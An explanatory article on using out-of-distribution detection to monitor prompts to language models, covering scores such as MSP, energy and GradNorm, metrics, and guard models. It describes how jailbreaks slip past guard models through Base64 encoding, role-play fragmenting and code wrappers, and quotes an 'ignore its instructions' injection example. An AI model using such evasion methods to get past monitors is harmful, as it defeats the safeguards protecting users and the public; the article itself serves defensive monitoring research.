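# Out-of-distribution detection and the runtime monitoring of harmful prompts

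## What out-of-distribution detection is and why it is used on prompts

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that are unlike the data a machine learning model was trained on. The field developed around image classifiers, and its name dates from 2017. Several research groups now apply it to prompts, the messages people send to large language models. They hope to catch requests for dangerous help and attempts to bypass a model's safety training while the model is running. This use assumes that harmful prompts are also unusual, an assumption that image classification did not need.

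### From a score to a decision

*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier that receives a selfie. The classifier can only output names of dishes, so it will label the face as one of them, possibly with high confidence. An OOD detector added to the classifier scores each image by how much it differs from the training photographs. If the selfie's score reaches a threshold that the developers chose in advance, the system rejects the picture or passes it to a person. Otherwise, the system keeps the classifier's label.

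The rule in *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for image detectors, is to flag an input $x$ if $S(x) \ge \lambda$ and accept it otherwise, where $S$ is the score and $\lambda$ the threshold. The hard part is finding a good $S$ and choosing the reference distribution, which is the data against which $S$ measures how unusual an input is.

Zhang and colleagues also offer a formal definition of OOD, having found none in earlier work. A distribution is OOD relative to the reference if, for any fraction below 100%, there is a region that contains more than that fraction of the distribution and where reference data have essentially no chance of falling. Photographs of cars are OOD by this definition relative to a dataset of labelled animals. The definition is strict because it excludes distributions that overlap with the reference to any real extent, and the prompts of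 malicious and innocent users may well overlap. Work on prompts tends to use OOD more loosely, to mean drawn from a different distribution than the reference data.

*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that the toll-road company Transurban built for its Australian customers, who ask it about invoices, automatic payments and account registration. Suppose the reference distribution is a few months of those questions. A message telling the assistant to ignore its instructions and explain how to pass a toll point without paying would probably score as unusual, and the system could block it. A harmless request for a pasta recipe would probably score as unusual too. But a question about how much mud makes a number plate unreadable to the cameras might score as normal if it is asked in the same matter-of-fact tone as the other questions.

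Whether a prompt counts as OOD depends on the reference set. If the reference is a language model's pretraining text, the large collection of writing from which it first learned language, recipes and muddy number plates are both ordinary. The reference set for AdaptiveGuard, a monitor built by Yang and colleagues, holds safe and unsafe prompts in plain English, so a bluntly worded criminal request is in-distribution, while a strange format stands out. If a detector's reference set holds only safe prompts, the same blunt request is supposed to be OOD.

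### Kinds of shift

An input can differ from the reference data in subject or form. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) illustrates both with a vision system. If the system encounters a bicycle for the first time, the new category is a semantic shift. If the system is used at night, the categories may all be familiar but look different, which is a covariate shift. In the notation of the survey by Yang and colleagues, where $X$ stands for inputs and $Y$ for labels, semantic shift changes $P(Y)$, and $P(X)$ with it, while covariate shift changes $P(X)$ but not the labels.

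Image researchers mostly want a detector to flag semantic shift and tolerate covariate shift. Zhang and colleagues, for example, count a blurry photograph of a dog as in-distribution because a good classifier should still recognise the dog. Prompt monitors, however, need to catch some covariate shifts. An attacker might encode a request for bomb-making instructions in Base64, which turns text into strings of letters, digits and a few symbols. This changes the form of the request but not its meaning, and the monitor should flag it. The monitor should let other covariate shifts through, such as a harmless conversation translated into Swahili. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) uses such translations to test for false alarms.

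Researchers also classify OOD data as near-OOD, which closely resembles the reference data, or far-OOD, which barely resembles it. For CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes such as aeroplanes, birds and trucks, Zhang and colleagues count pictures of other objects, such as bottles or apples, as near, and handwritten digits and surface textures as far. The distinction is not always clear-cut. For ImageNet, which has a thousand varied categories, they could not separate near from far by meaning, so they grouped the test sets by how difficult they were for detectors. They classify iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, as far, but the survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) lists it as near.

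### Monitors, guard models and two kinds of harmful prompt

A runtime monitor is a component that scores a system's inputs or outputs during use and can block them or pass them to a person. The idea comes from safety engineering. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) applies it to software that finds the runway in camera images as an aircraft lands. A monitor for a language model may use the prompt, the draft reply or the model's internal activations.

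Guard models, such as Meta's Llama Guard, are a common kind of monitor for language models. They are classifiers trained on text labelled safe or unsafe. An OOD detector can do the same job, but its score measures how closely a prompt resembles the reference data rather than how harmful the prompt is.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) sorts the prompts that a monitor should stop into four families. Harmful requests simply ask for restricted content, while jailbreaks use role-play, framing or other devices to get past a model's safety training. Prompt injections hijack a model's instructions, often from inside a document or email, and the fourth family consists of attempts to extract hidden system information. One of the paper's sample harmful requests asks for ways to obtain and use firearms illegally. It is short, grammatical and plain, and differs from a question about buying a car only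 in its subject. The sample jailbreak has the model imagine two bots, one of which wants to understand how botulinum toxin is made. Other jailbreaks contain special characters or encoded text and look unlike anything a normal user would type.

The argument for treating harmful prompts as OOD usually concerns jailbreaks. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) hypothesizes that jailbreaks are OOD for a language model while benign prompts match its training data. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) goes further and calls jailbreaks and similar attacks OOD by definition, since they must deviate from natural language to work. That is plausible for a Base64 string but much less so for a story about two bots in fluent English. A plainly worded harmful request doesn't need to deviate from natural language at all.

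### AUROC and FPR95

Two figures recur throughout this literature. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the detector catches 95% of the positives, and lower is better. Take an invented test with 20 harmless and 20 harmful prompts, where a higher score means more unusual:

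| Score | Harmless prompts | Harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 18 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 |

Pairing every harmful prompt with every harmless one gives 400 pairs. Each of the 18 harmful prompts with a score of 6 outscores 19 harmless ones, and each of the other two, which have lower scores, outscores 12. The detector therefore ranks 366 pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 366/400, or about 0.92. With harmful prompts as the positive class, catching 95% of them means catching 19. This requires lowering the threshold to 3, where the detector also flags 8 of the 20 harmless prompts, giving an FPR95 of 40%.

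If the harmless prompts are the positive class instead, the detector has to accept 19 of the 20, which a threshold of 5 achieves. The false positives are then the harmful prompts it accepts, which are 2 of 20, or 10%. The detector and its scores haven't changed, and AUROC is still 0.92 as long as the direction of the score is flipped along with the class. FPR95 has dropped from 40% to 10% because it now counts missed harmful prompts instead of false alarms.

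Image papers usually treat the in-distribution class as positive, so Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe FPR95 as the share of OOD samples that a detector mistakes for in-distribution ones. Ganguly and colleagues instead define it as the share of safe prompts flagged when the detector catches 95% of the harmful ones. FPR95 figures from the two literatures are therefore not comparable.

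Image benchmarks also differ on which class counts as positive. The first *OpenOOD* benchmark (2022) used in-distribution images, and version 1.5 switched to OOD images. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a medical-imaging benchmark, treats OOD images as positive for AUROC but measures FPR95 at the threshold where the detector correctly identifies 95% of in-distribution images.

AUROC avoids most of this confusion, but it can hide the choice of whether high or low values count as harmful. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) detects jailbreaks from changes in entropy, a measure of a model's uncertainty, as a prompt passes through the model's layers. It treats harmful prompts as the positive class. Harmful prompts lower the measure in Llama and Qwen3 models and raise it in Gemma, so the paper computes AUROC in whichever direction suits each model. Someone with no labelled harmful prompts would not know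 which direction to choose.

### The gap in guard models

A guard model learns to recognize harmful prompts from examples, and attackers keep producing new ones. Before building AdaptiveGuard, Yang and colleagues disguised each of 100 unsafe prompts, written in ordinary English, in three ways. Llama Guard blocked 72% of the plain versions, 50% when a role-play template split the request into fragments, 20% when program code surrounded it, and 12% when it was encoded in Base64. The requests were the same in every version, so the drop was due to their form alone.

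Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found a similar pattern across ten public guard models. The most accurate overall, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, correctly classified 91.0% of prompts from public datasets but only 33.8% of 145 prompts that Young added for the study. All ten did worse on the new prompts, though one of IBM's models dropped only 6.5 points. This evidence is less clear than the disguise test because many of the new prompts were framed as business or research tasks, so some of the drop may have occurred because the prompts were harder, not just unfamiliar. The result is still consistent with *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), which argues that detectors trained on fixed labelled sets don't account for how jailbreaks change over time.

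OOD detection is appealing because it needs no list of harms. In theory, a detector that models normal use well enough will flag a new attack the first time anyone tries it. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, add that a detector built without unsafe examples has no bias towards any particular category of harm.

Dario and colleagues set out the opposing view that OOD detection in safety-critical systems generally is at best a rough proxy for the failures that matter, since a model can handle some unfamiliar inputs and fail on familiar ones. Applied to prompts, the objection is that many harmful requests are ordinary and many unusual requests are harmless.

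### Three ways to use it

How serious that objection is depends on how the detector is used. Some researchers, such as Ganguly et al. and Chen et al., use OOD detection as the whole safeguard. They fit a detector to safe prompts and flag whatever departs from them. Errors then affect the user or the public directly, because the detector blocks odd but harmless prompts and lets ordinary-looking harmful ones through. This approach is also less accurate. Across six language models, the two detectors that Chen et al. propose reached AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.94, while a simple classifier trained with unsafe examples reached 0.97 to 0.99.

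The detector can supplement a guard model. Feng and colleagues flag a conversation if the guard model rates it unsafe or if the detector rates it unlike the training data. The guard model can then handle familiar harms in ordinary language, and the main drawback of adding the detector is extra false alarms. Feng and colleagues accept that drawback and suggest that developers add harmless but unusual examples to the training data as they turn up. AdaptiveGuard is a variant in which an OOD flag also triggers an update of the guard model, so that it learns the new attack. Its developers included some jailbreaks in training as examples of unusual data, a technique known as outlier exposure.

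The remaining approach still uses the scores but does not compare them with a reference distribution. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the model's logits, the raw scores it gives to each candidate for the next token (a word or piece of a word). The method takes the 50 highest logits at each of the first five output positions, converts them to negative log-probabilities and feeds them to a support vector machine, a standard classifier that learns a boundary from labelled examples. The method does not have to assume that harmful prompts are unusual, because the classifier learns from the labels which patterns go with attacks. But this training requires examples of known attacks, and OOD detection was attractive because it avoided that requirement.

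## What logit, energy and gradient-norm scores compute

The best-known OOD scores need no labelled attacks. Each is a fixed formula that turns a trained classifier's outputs into a single number. Researchers designed them for image classifiers, which produce one logit per class, such as "dog" or "truck", but the formulas also work on a guard model, which may have only two classes, "safe" and "unsafe".

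Suppose a guard model reads a prompt and produces a logit of 4 for "safe" and 0 for "unsafe". The softmax function converts the logits $f_1, \dots, f_C$ of $C$ classes into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{f_c}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{f_j}}$$

Here $e^4$ is about 54.6 and $e^0$ is 1, so the probability of "safe" is 54.6/55.6, or 0.982. Some versions first divide the logits by a temperature $T$. A $T$ above 1 brings the probabilities closer together. $T = 1$, the setting recommended in the original papers on the energy score and GradNorm, leaves the logits unchanged.

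### Maximum softmax probability and maximum logit

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is the probability the classifier assigns to its top class. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed flagging inputs with a low MSP because they had found that classifiers tend to be less confident about inputs that are misclassified or come from a different distribution.

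They did not treat the probability as a reliable measure of confidence. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average MSP was 91%. But real digits tended to score higher, so MSP still separated them from noise with an AUROC of 0.90.

One of their tests resembles a two-class guard model. They trained a small classifier to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, then gave it product reviews. The unfamiliar text made the classifier unsure, with an average MSP of only 62%, and the AUROC was 0.95.

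MSP can fail when some classes are very similar. A classifier with many dog breeds may recognise a dog but split the probability between two breeds, so MSP marks the picture as unusual. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposed using the maximum logit, without converting it to a probability. A low maximum logit marks an input as unusual.

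An invented example with 1,000 classes shows how MSP and the maximum logit can differ. A familiar dog gets a logit of 10 for each of two breeds and 0 for everything else, so its MSP is 0.49. An unfamiliar object gets a logit of 7 for one class and 0 for the rest, so its MSP is 0.52. MSP wrongly ranks the dog as more unusual, while the maximum logit, which is 10 for the dog and 7 for the object, ranks them correctly.

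Switching to the maximum logit made almost no difference with the ten classes of CIFAR-10, but with hundreds of classes it raised AUROC by more than ten points on some test sets. A guard model that only chooses between "safe" and "unsafe" has no similar classes to split the probability between, so this argument for the maximum logit doesn't apply to it, though it could apply to a guard model with many overlapping categories of harm.

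### The energy score

The energy score uses all the logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it as

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{c=1}^{C} e^{f_c}$$

For logits of 4 and 0, the energy is $-\log 55.6$, or −4.018. Familiar inputs should have low (strongly negative) energies, and the detector flags inputs whose energy is too high. Many papers drop the minus sign so that familiar inputs get higher scores.

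Taking the logarithm of MSP shows how the three scores are related:

$$\log \text{MSP} = f_{\max} + E(x)$$

According to Liu and colleagues, familiar inputs tend to have a higher maximum logit $f_{\max}$ and a lower energy. The log of the MSP is the sum of the two, so these differences partly cancel. In their example, a CIFAR-10 classifier gave a CIFAR-10 picture and an OOD photograph of a house number similar MSPs (1.0 and 0.99) but quite different energies (−11.19 and −7.11).

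Negative energy is much closer to the maximum logit, since it always lies between $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\max} + \log C$. With two classes, $\log C$ is about 0.69, so the two scores can rank a pair of inputs differently only if the inputs' maximum logits differ by less than that.

The theoretical argument for energy concerns probability density, which describes how likely each possible input is under the reference distribution. Energy-based models write this density as

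$$p(x) = \frac{e^{-E(x)}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is a constant that makes the total probability 1. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, pointed out that the logits of any classifier define such a model. Since $Z$ is the same for every input, ranking inputs by energy would rank them by density, and nobody would need to calculate $Z$. Liu and colleagues accordingly describe energy as theoretically aligned with the density of the inputs.

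However, the formula defines *a* density, which need not be that of the training data. Ordinary training minimises $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. In terms of logits, this loss is

$$-f_y + \log \sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{f_j}$$

Adding 6 to every logit lowers the first part of the loss by 6 and raises the second by 6, so the loss stays the same. The class probabilities also stay the same, but the energy falls by 6. Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of familiar inputs because it raises the logit of the correct class. Training may often do this, but it can reduce the loss just as well by lowering the other logits.

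Grathwohl and colleagues used this freedom by training their classifier to model the density of the images as well as their labels, so that the overall level of the logits would carry information. This required repeatedly generating artificial images during training, a slow and sometimes unstable process that Liu and colleagues wanted to avoid.

Yixuan Li, who co-authored the energy paper, later worked on a version of the score with a firmer basis. In *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector*, Burapacheep and Li (2024) write that OOD scores for classifiers are often heuristic and lack a rigorous interpretation as likelihoods. Their method scales each input's feature vector, the numbers that enter the classifier's last layer, to the same length. It then models each class as a cluster of these vectors around one direction. If the features follow that pattern and the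 classes are equally common, the logarithm of the summed exponentials equals the log density of the features, up to a fixed scale and an added constant. Because this is the density of the features rather than of the raw inputs, the score can't distinguish two inputs that the network represents identically.

Even a model built to estimate density can fail as an OOD detector. Grathwohl and colleagues report that Glow, a generative image model trained on CIFAR-10, almost always gave pictures of house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10 pictures, resulting in an AUROC of 0.05. In their own jointly trained model, density reached an AUROC of 0.67 on the same task and MSP reached 0.89. The energy score's link to density is therefore a weak reason to prefer it, and the evidence for it is mainly experimental.

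### Training with energy margins

Liu and colleagues also proposed a way to train a classifier so that its energies separate familiar from unusual inputs. In this form of outlier exposure, the usual classification loss stays in place, and a second loss penalises energies on the wrong side of two limits:

$$L_{\text{energy}} = \underset{\text{reference}}{\text{mean}} \big[\max(0,\, E(x) - m_{\text{in}})^2\big] + \underset{\text{outliers}}{\text{mean}} \big[\max(0,\, m_{\text{out}} - E(x))^2\big]$$

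Reference inputs should have energies below $m_{\text{in}}$, and outliers should have energies above $m_{\text{out}}$. An input on the wrong side of its limit receives a penalty equal to the square of its distance from that limit. For CIFAR-10, the best limits were $m_{\text{in}} = -23$ and $m_{\text{out}} = -5$. A reference image with an energy of −20 is 3 above its limit, so its penalty is 9. An outlier with an energy of −11 is 6 below its limit, so its penalty is 36. A reference image at −25 receives no penalty. The paper's main text swaps the ranges it tried for the two limits, but its appendix gives the values in the right order.

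The outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of web images, after the researchers removed any that also appeared in the CIFAR datasets. They fine-tuned an existing classifier for ten passes through the data, giving the energy loss a weight of 0.1. They also tried a single margin that only required outliers to have higher energies than familiar images. With that margin, the difference between the two groups could settle, but the energies kept drifting. Two separate limits prevent this drift by fixing the overall level of the logits, which ordinary training does not determine.

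The density argument no longer describes what this training produces. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, worked out the energy that a perfectly trained model would assign:

$$E(x) = q(x)\, m_{\text{in}} + \big(1 - q(x)\big)\, m_{\text{out}}$$

Here $q(x)$ is the probability that an input came from the reference data rather than the training outliers. With the CIFAR-10 limits, the ideal energy is −23 for an input that is certainly from the reference data and −14 for one that is equally likely to be from either source. The ideal energy is therefore equivalent to the output of an ordinary two-class classifier that separates reference data from the chosen outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may not reach this ideal, but they found that several methods of this type performed similarly when trained in the same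 way.

For prompts, the trained energy score therefore depends heavily on the outliers used in training. If these are jailbreaks, as in AdaptiveGuard, the score is close to a classifier for known attacks. It may still catch new attacks, but only if they resemble the known ones more than they resemble the reference prompts.

### GradNorm and its last-layer form

GradNorm, from *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (Huang, Geng and Li, 2021), scores an input by the total size of the network's gradients. The gradient for each weight measures how quickly the loss would change if that weight changed. GradNorm calculates these gradients after training and leaves the weights unchanged. A small total suggests that the input is unusual.

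The loss they use is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It compares the classifier's output with a uniform distribution, in which every class has probability $1/C$:

$$D = -\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \log p_c - \log C$$

The divergence is zero if the output is uniform. Huang and colleagues expect familiar inputs to have a large divergence, and therefore larger gradients, because the classifier usually concentrates its probability on one class.

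For the last layer, a short derivation gives the exact size of the gradients. Writing the probabilities in terms of logits turns the loss into

$$D = \log \sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{f_j} - \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} f_c - \log C$$

The derivative of the first part with respect to the logit $f_c$ is $p_c$, and the derivative of the second part is $-1/C$. Together they give

$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial f_c} = p_c - \frac{1}{C}$$

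The last layer calculates each logit as a weighted sum of the features $h_i$, plus a constant: $f_c = \sum_i W_{ic} h_i + b_c$. Changing the weight $W_{ic}$ therefore changes $f_c$ in proportion to $h_i$, and the gradient for that weight is

$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial W_{ic}} = h_i \left(p_c - \frac{1}{C}\right)$$

GradNorm adds up the absolute values of these gradients, which is their L1 norm. Since every gradient is a feature multiplied by a number for the class, the sum splits into two factors:

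$$\text{GradNorm}(x) = \left(\sum_i |h_i|\right) \left(\sum_{c=1}^{C} \left|\frac{1}{C} - p_c\right|\right)$$

As a check, take a network with two features, 3 and −1, and two classes with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The four gradients are 1.2, −1.2, −0.4 and 0.4, and their absolute values sum to 3.2. The formula also gives 3.2, by multiplying a feature norm of 4 by an output term of 0.8.

GradNorm doesn't require a backward pass, the extra calculation that works out gradients by going back through the network, because it can use the features and probabilities the classifier has already calculated for its prediction. This shortcut only covers the last layer, but the last-layer version also worked best. On ImageNet, Huang and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.863 with the last layer's gradients and 0.811 with those of all layers.

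The output term measures how far the model's output distribution is from the uniform distribution. *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* (Igoe, Chung et al., 2022) points out that this is the total variation distance between the two, up to a factor of two. The term is zero when all classes are equally likely and reaches its maximum, $2(1 - 1/C)$, when one class has all the probability.

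Hendrycks and Gimpel had already tried the divergence from a uniform distribution in 2016, and they mention in a footnote that its results closely tracked those of MSP. The new part of GradNorm is the feature norm. In the ImageNet tests by Huang and colleagues, the product of the feature norm and the output term had an average AUROC of 0.863, compared with 0.747 for the feature norm alone and 0.817 for the output term alone.

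### Two opposite intuitions about gradients

Lee and AlRegib (2020) had argued earlier, in *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, that unusual inputs should produce larger gradients, the opposite of what GradNorm assumes. They reasoned that gradients show how much a network would have to change to represent an input properly. Their example is a classifier for dogs and horses that is given a picture with the label "car". If the picture shows a dog, the network already has suitable features and only needs to connect them to the new label. If the picture is unfamiliar, the network must also learn new features, so the gradients should be larger.

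Their experiments used a label that marks every class as correct. They measured the gradients throughout the network and trained a small detector on them. In a network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the gradients were smaller for digits than for other kinds of image. A follow-up, *Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis* (2023), reports the same pattern.

The two intuitions can both be right because they concern different losses. Huang and colleagues found that familiar images produced larger gradients when the target was a uniform distribution, but smaller ones when the target was the model's predicted class. This reversal follows from the last-layer formula. Its output term is the distance from a uniform output when the target is uniform, but $2(1 - \text{MSP})$ when the target is the predicted class, which shrinks as the model becomes more confident.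 For logits of 4 and 0 and a feature norm of 20, the gradient norm is 19.3 with a uniform target and 0.72 with the predicted class as the target.

*GROOD* (2023) measures gradients relative to an artificial point that represents OOD data, and familiar images again have smaller gradients.

Lee and AlRegib used a loss that treats each class separately and pushes every probability towards 1, rather than towards $1/C$. Igoe and colleagues mistakenly describe the method as using a uniform target too, which would make the two papers directly contradict each other. The high AUROCs of Lee and AlRegib's detector are also weak evidence about which direction is correct, because the detector was trained on gradients from both familiar and unfamiliar datasets and could use whichever pattern separated them. Huang and colleagues object that training on the same OOD datasets used for testing can also exaggerate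 performance.

Recent papers still disagree about the direction of the GradNorm score. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) incorrectly describes OOD inputs as tending to have larger gradients. *DAVIS* (2026) and *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) correctly describe in-distribution inputs as tending to have larger gradients. Implementing the score with the wrong sign would turn an AUROC of 0.9 into 0.1.

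Igoe and colleagues questioned whether gradients were responsible for GradNorm's success at all. They took classifiers trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, and tested each classifier on the other two datasets. This gave six pairings of reference and OOD data:

| Score | Average AUROC over six pairings |
|---|---|
| GradNorm, all layers | 0.892 |
| GradNorm, last layer | 0.906 |
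| MSP | 0.932 |
| GradNorm's output term alone | 0.935 |

The output term alone beat last-layer GradNorm in five of the six pairings, so including the feature norm usually made the score worse. The exception was the CIFAR-10 classifier on house numbers, where GradNorm reached 0.995 and the output term 0.948. GradNorm also did better on average on ImageNet, with 0.864 against 0.816. The feature norm seems to help with some classifiers and hurt with others. Multiplying the feature norm by the negative energy instead of the output term gave 0.879 on ImageNet, which beat GradNorm without using gradients.

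Igoe and colleagues also tested Lee and AlRegib's explanation that gradients reveal a need for new features. A network could fit a single input to an arbitrary label without learning any useful features, so they designed a loss that also included a training image from each class. If the explanation were right, gradients from the whole network should then be more informative than those from the last layer. They were less informative, with an average AUROC of 0.787, against 0.925 for the last layer.

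This result is weaker than the averages suggest. In four of the pairings, the two versions were within 0.03 of each other. The difference came almost entirely from the CIFAR-10 classifier, for which the whole-network version was no better than guessing. For last-layer GradNorm, however, the formula is conclusive, because the score uses only the feature norm and the output probabilities.

### What the scores measure in a two-class guard model

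With only two classes, several of these scores become equivalent. Let $d$ be the gap between the "safe" and "unsafe" logits. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the larger exponential gives

$$\text{MSP} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-|d|}}$$

The other class must have probability $1 - \text{MSP}$. GradNorm's output term is therefore

$$\left|\tfrac{1}{2} - \text{MSP}\right| + \left|\tfrac{1}{2} - (1 - \text{MSP})\right| = 2\,\text{MSP} - 1$$

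Entropy also depends only on MSP:

$$H = -\text{MSP} \log \text{MSP} - (1 - \text{MSP}) \log (1 - \text{MSP})$$

MSP and GradNorm's output term rise as the gap between the two logits widens, while entropy falls. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) introduces a newer score, LogitGap, which is the average difference between the top logit and the others. With two classes, this is $|d|$.

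Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that two scores have the same AUROC on all possible data if and only if one is a strictly increasing function of the other. On a two-class guard model, all four scores meet this condition once the sign of entropy is reversed, so they would have the same AUROC and FPR95, and comparing them would be pointless. The full GradNorm score can give different results, but only because it includes the feature norm.

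The table shows four prompts, each with an assumed feature norm of 20:

| Logits (safe, unsafe) | Guard's verdict | MSP | Energy | GradNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | Safe | 0.982 | −4.018 | 19.3 |
| (0, 4) | Unsafe | 0.982 | −4.018 | 19.3 |
| (10, 6) | Safe | 0.982 | −10.018 | 19.3 |
| (4, 4) | Undecided | 0.500 | −4.693 | 0 |

All three scores treat prompts that the guard model confidently rates safe the same as those it confidently rates unsafe. MSP and GradNorm's output term use the size of the gap between the safe and unsafe logits but discard its sign, which gives the guard model's verdict. A monitor that relied on MSP alone would therefore let through a prompt that the guard model confidently rates unsafe.

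A developer can avoid that mistake by using the verdict as well. The monitor would then flag every prompt that the guard model rates as unsafe, and MSP would add only those rated as safe with low confidence. This could catch some jailbreaks, because they may make the guard model unsure, as the product reviews did with the film-review classifier. But a jailbreak that produces a confident verdict of "safe" would pass both checks.

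Energy does distinguish the first prompt from the third, rating the third as far more familiar because it has higher logits with the same gap. This distinction is useful only if the level of the logits reflects familiarity, which ordinary training does not ensure. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports that familiar and OOD images often have similar average logits. If that were also true of prompts in a two-class guard model, energy would mostly reflect the size of the gap, as the other scores do.

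Energy can also rank a prompt with an undecided verdict as more familiar than one with a confident verdict. The fourth prompt has a lower energy than the first because both of its logits are high, even though they are too close together to give a clear verdict. MSP and GradNorm would flag the fourth prompt before any of the others.

A guard model that writes its verdict as text has a logit for every token in its vocabulary, so a developer has to choose which logits to use in the scores. The two-class formulas apply if the scores use only the two tokens that stand for "safe" and "unsafe". Using the whole vocabulary would give different values, because a high logit for any other token would lower both the MSP and the energy.

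## When unusual inputs and harmful inputs coincide in theory

OOD scores can detect harmful prompts only if such prompts also tend to be unusual. Whether a prompt is harmful depends on what a helpful answer would enable someone to do, not on how closely it resembles the reference data. With customer questions in plain English as the reference, the two properties combine in four ways:

| | Harmless | Harmful |
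|---|---|---|
| **Usual** | "How do I change the card on my account?" | "How can I read my girlfriend's messages without her knowing?" |
| **Unusual** | A birthday poem encoded in Base64 | The request about the messages, encoded in Base64 |

An ideal OOD detector accepts the top row and flags the bottom row. It therefore misses the plain request about the messages and raises a false alarm over the poem. It makes a good safety monitor only if prompts like these two are rare.

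Some prompts are harmful only because of who sends them. A question about which cleaning products give off toxic gas when mixed could come from a worried parent or from someone who wants to hurt a flatmate. If both type the same words, no score computed from the prompt alone can be used to distinguish them.

### The case that jailbreaks must be unusual

The best argument that harmful prompts will be unusual starts from safety training, in which developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests. If the training works, the model refuses requests that resemble its training examples, so anyone who wants an answer to a harmful request needs a prompt unlike those examples. Developers also train against jailbreaks that become popular, so the ones that still work should be new or rare. Ganguly and colleagues add that legitimate prompts, though varied, occupy a fairly concentrated region of the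 space in which a model represents meaning. They prove that their measures can detect several kinds of difference from safe prompts, but whether harmful prompts differ in those ways has to be tested empirically.

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, describe a mechanism that would make jailbreaks unusual inputs. Pretraining uses a larger and more varied dataset than safety training, so a model acquires abilities that its safety training does not cover. The paper uses the term "mismatched generalization" for attacks that exploit this gap with inputs that are OOD for the safety-training data but within the scope of pretraining. The main example is Base64. A large model learns to read it during pretraining, but safety training probably includes no requests written in it, so the model follows the instruction instead of refusing.

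Wei and colleagues tested this on 32 harmful prompts with the leading models of early 2023. Under a Base64 attack, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of the prompts and Claude v1.3 to 38%, compared with 3% and 0% for the unaltered prompts. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to only 3%, and 91% of its responses were unclear, apparently because it could not follow encoded instructions. To succeed, an attack of this type must therefore use inputs that safety training did not cover but that the model learned to understand in pretraining.

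The paper also proposes a second cause of jailbreaks, "competing objectives", which does not require unusual inputs. Models learn to follow instructions and continue text plausibly as well as to refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these goals conflict. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a harmful request presented as an innocent educational question. Wei and colleagues attribute such failures more to the training objective than to gaps in the data, so these prompts might work even if safety training had included similar ones. Two simple attacks based on competing objectives succeeded on 22% and 25% of the prompts with GPT-4.

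Both causes remain hypotheses. Wei and colleagues could not see the training data of the models they tested, so their evidence is indirect, and the 2025 taxonomy still describes the reasons for these failures as insufficiently understood.

### Four possible reference distributions

The argument is strongest when the reference is the model's safety-training data, because mismatched generalization is defined by distance from that data. But much harmless use is also far from it, since pretraining covers so much more. Safety-training data also differs between models. One popular role-play jailbreak worked on 75% of the prompts with GPT-4 and on none with Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had probably trained to refuse harmful role-play. Claude also refused a harmless request in the same format. Outside developers who want to build a monitor usually can't see the safety-training data.

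The argument fails when the reference is pretraining text. For a jailbreak to work, the model has to understand it, and the model learned to understand text from pretraining. A detector could still catch attacks that contain strange strings, but probably not those in fluent English.

When a detector's reference set contains only safe prompts, whether a blunt harmful request stands out depends on which safe prompts the set includes. Adding questions about chemistry, crime novels and home security brings the set closer to harmful requests, so those requests stand out less. If developers leave such questions out, the detector will flag them when chemists and novelists ask them.

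If a detector is fitted to live user traffic, whether harmful prompts look unusual depends on the service. Role-play would be strange in Transurban's toll-road assistant, but it is routine in a general-purpose assistant that people use to write fiction. Live traffic also includes attacks, so if a jailbreak spreads and the developers refit the detector to recent traffic, the jailbreak will start to look normal.

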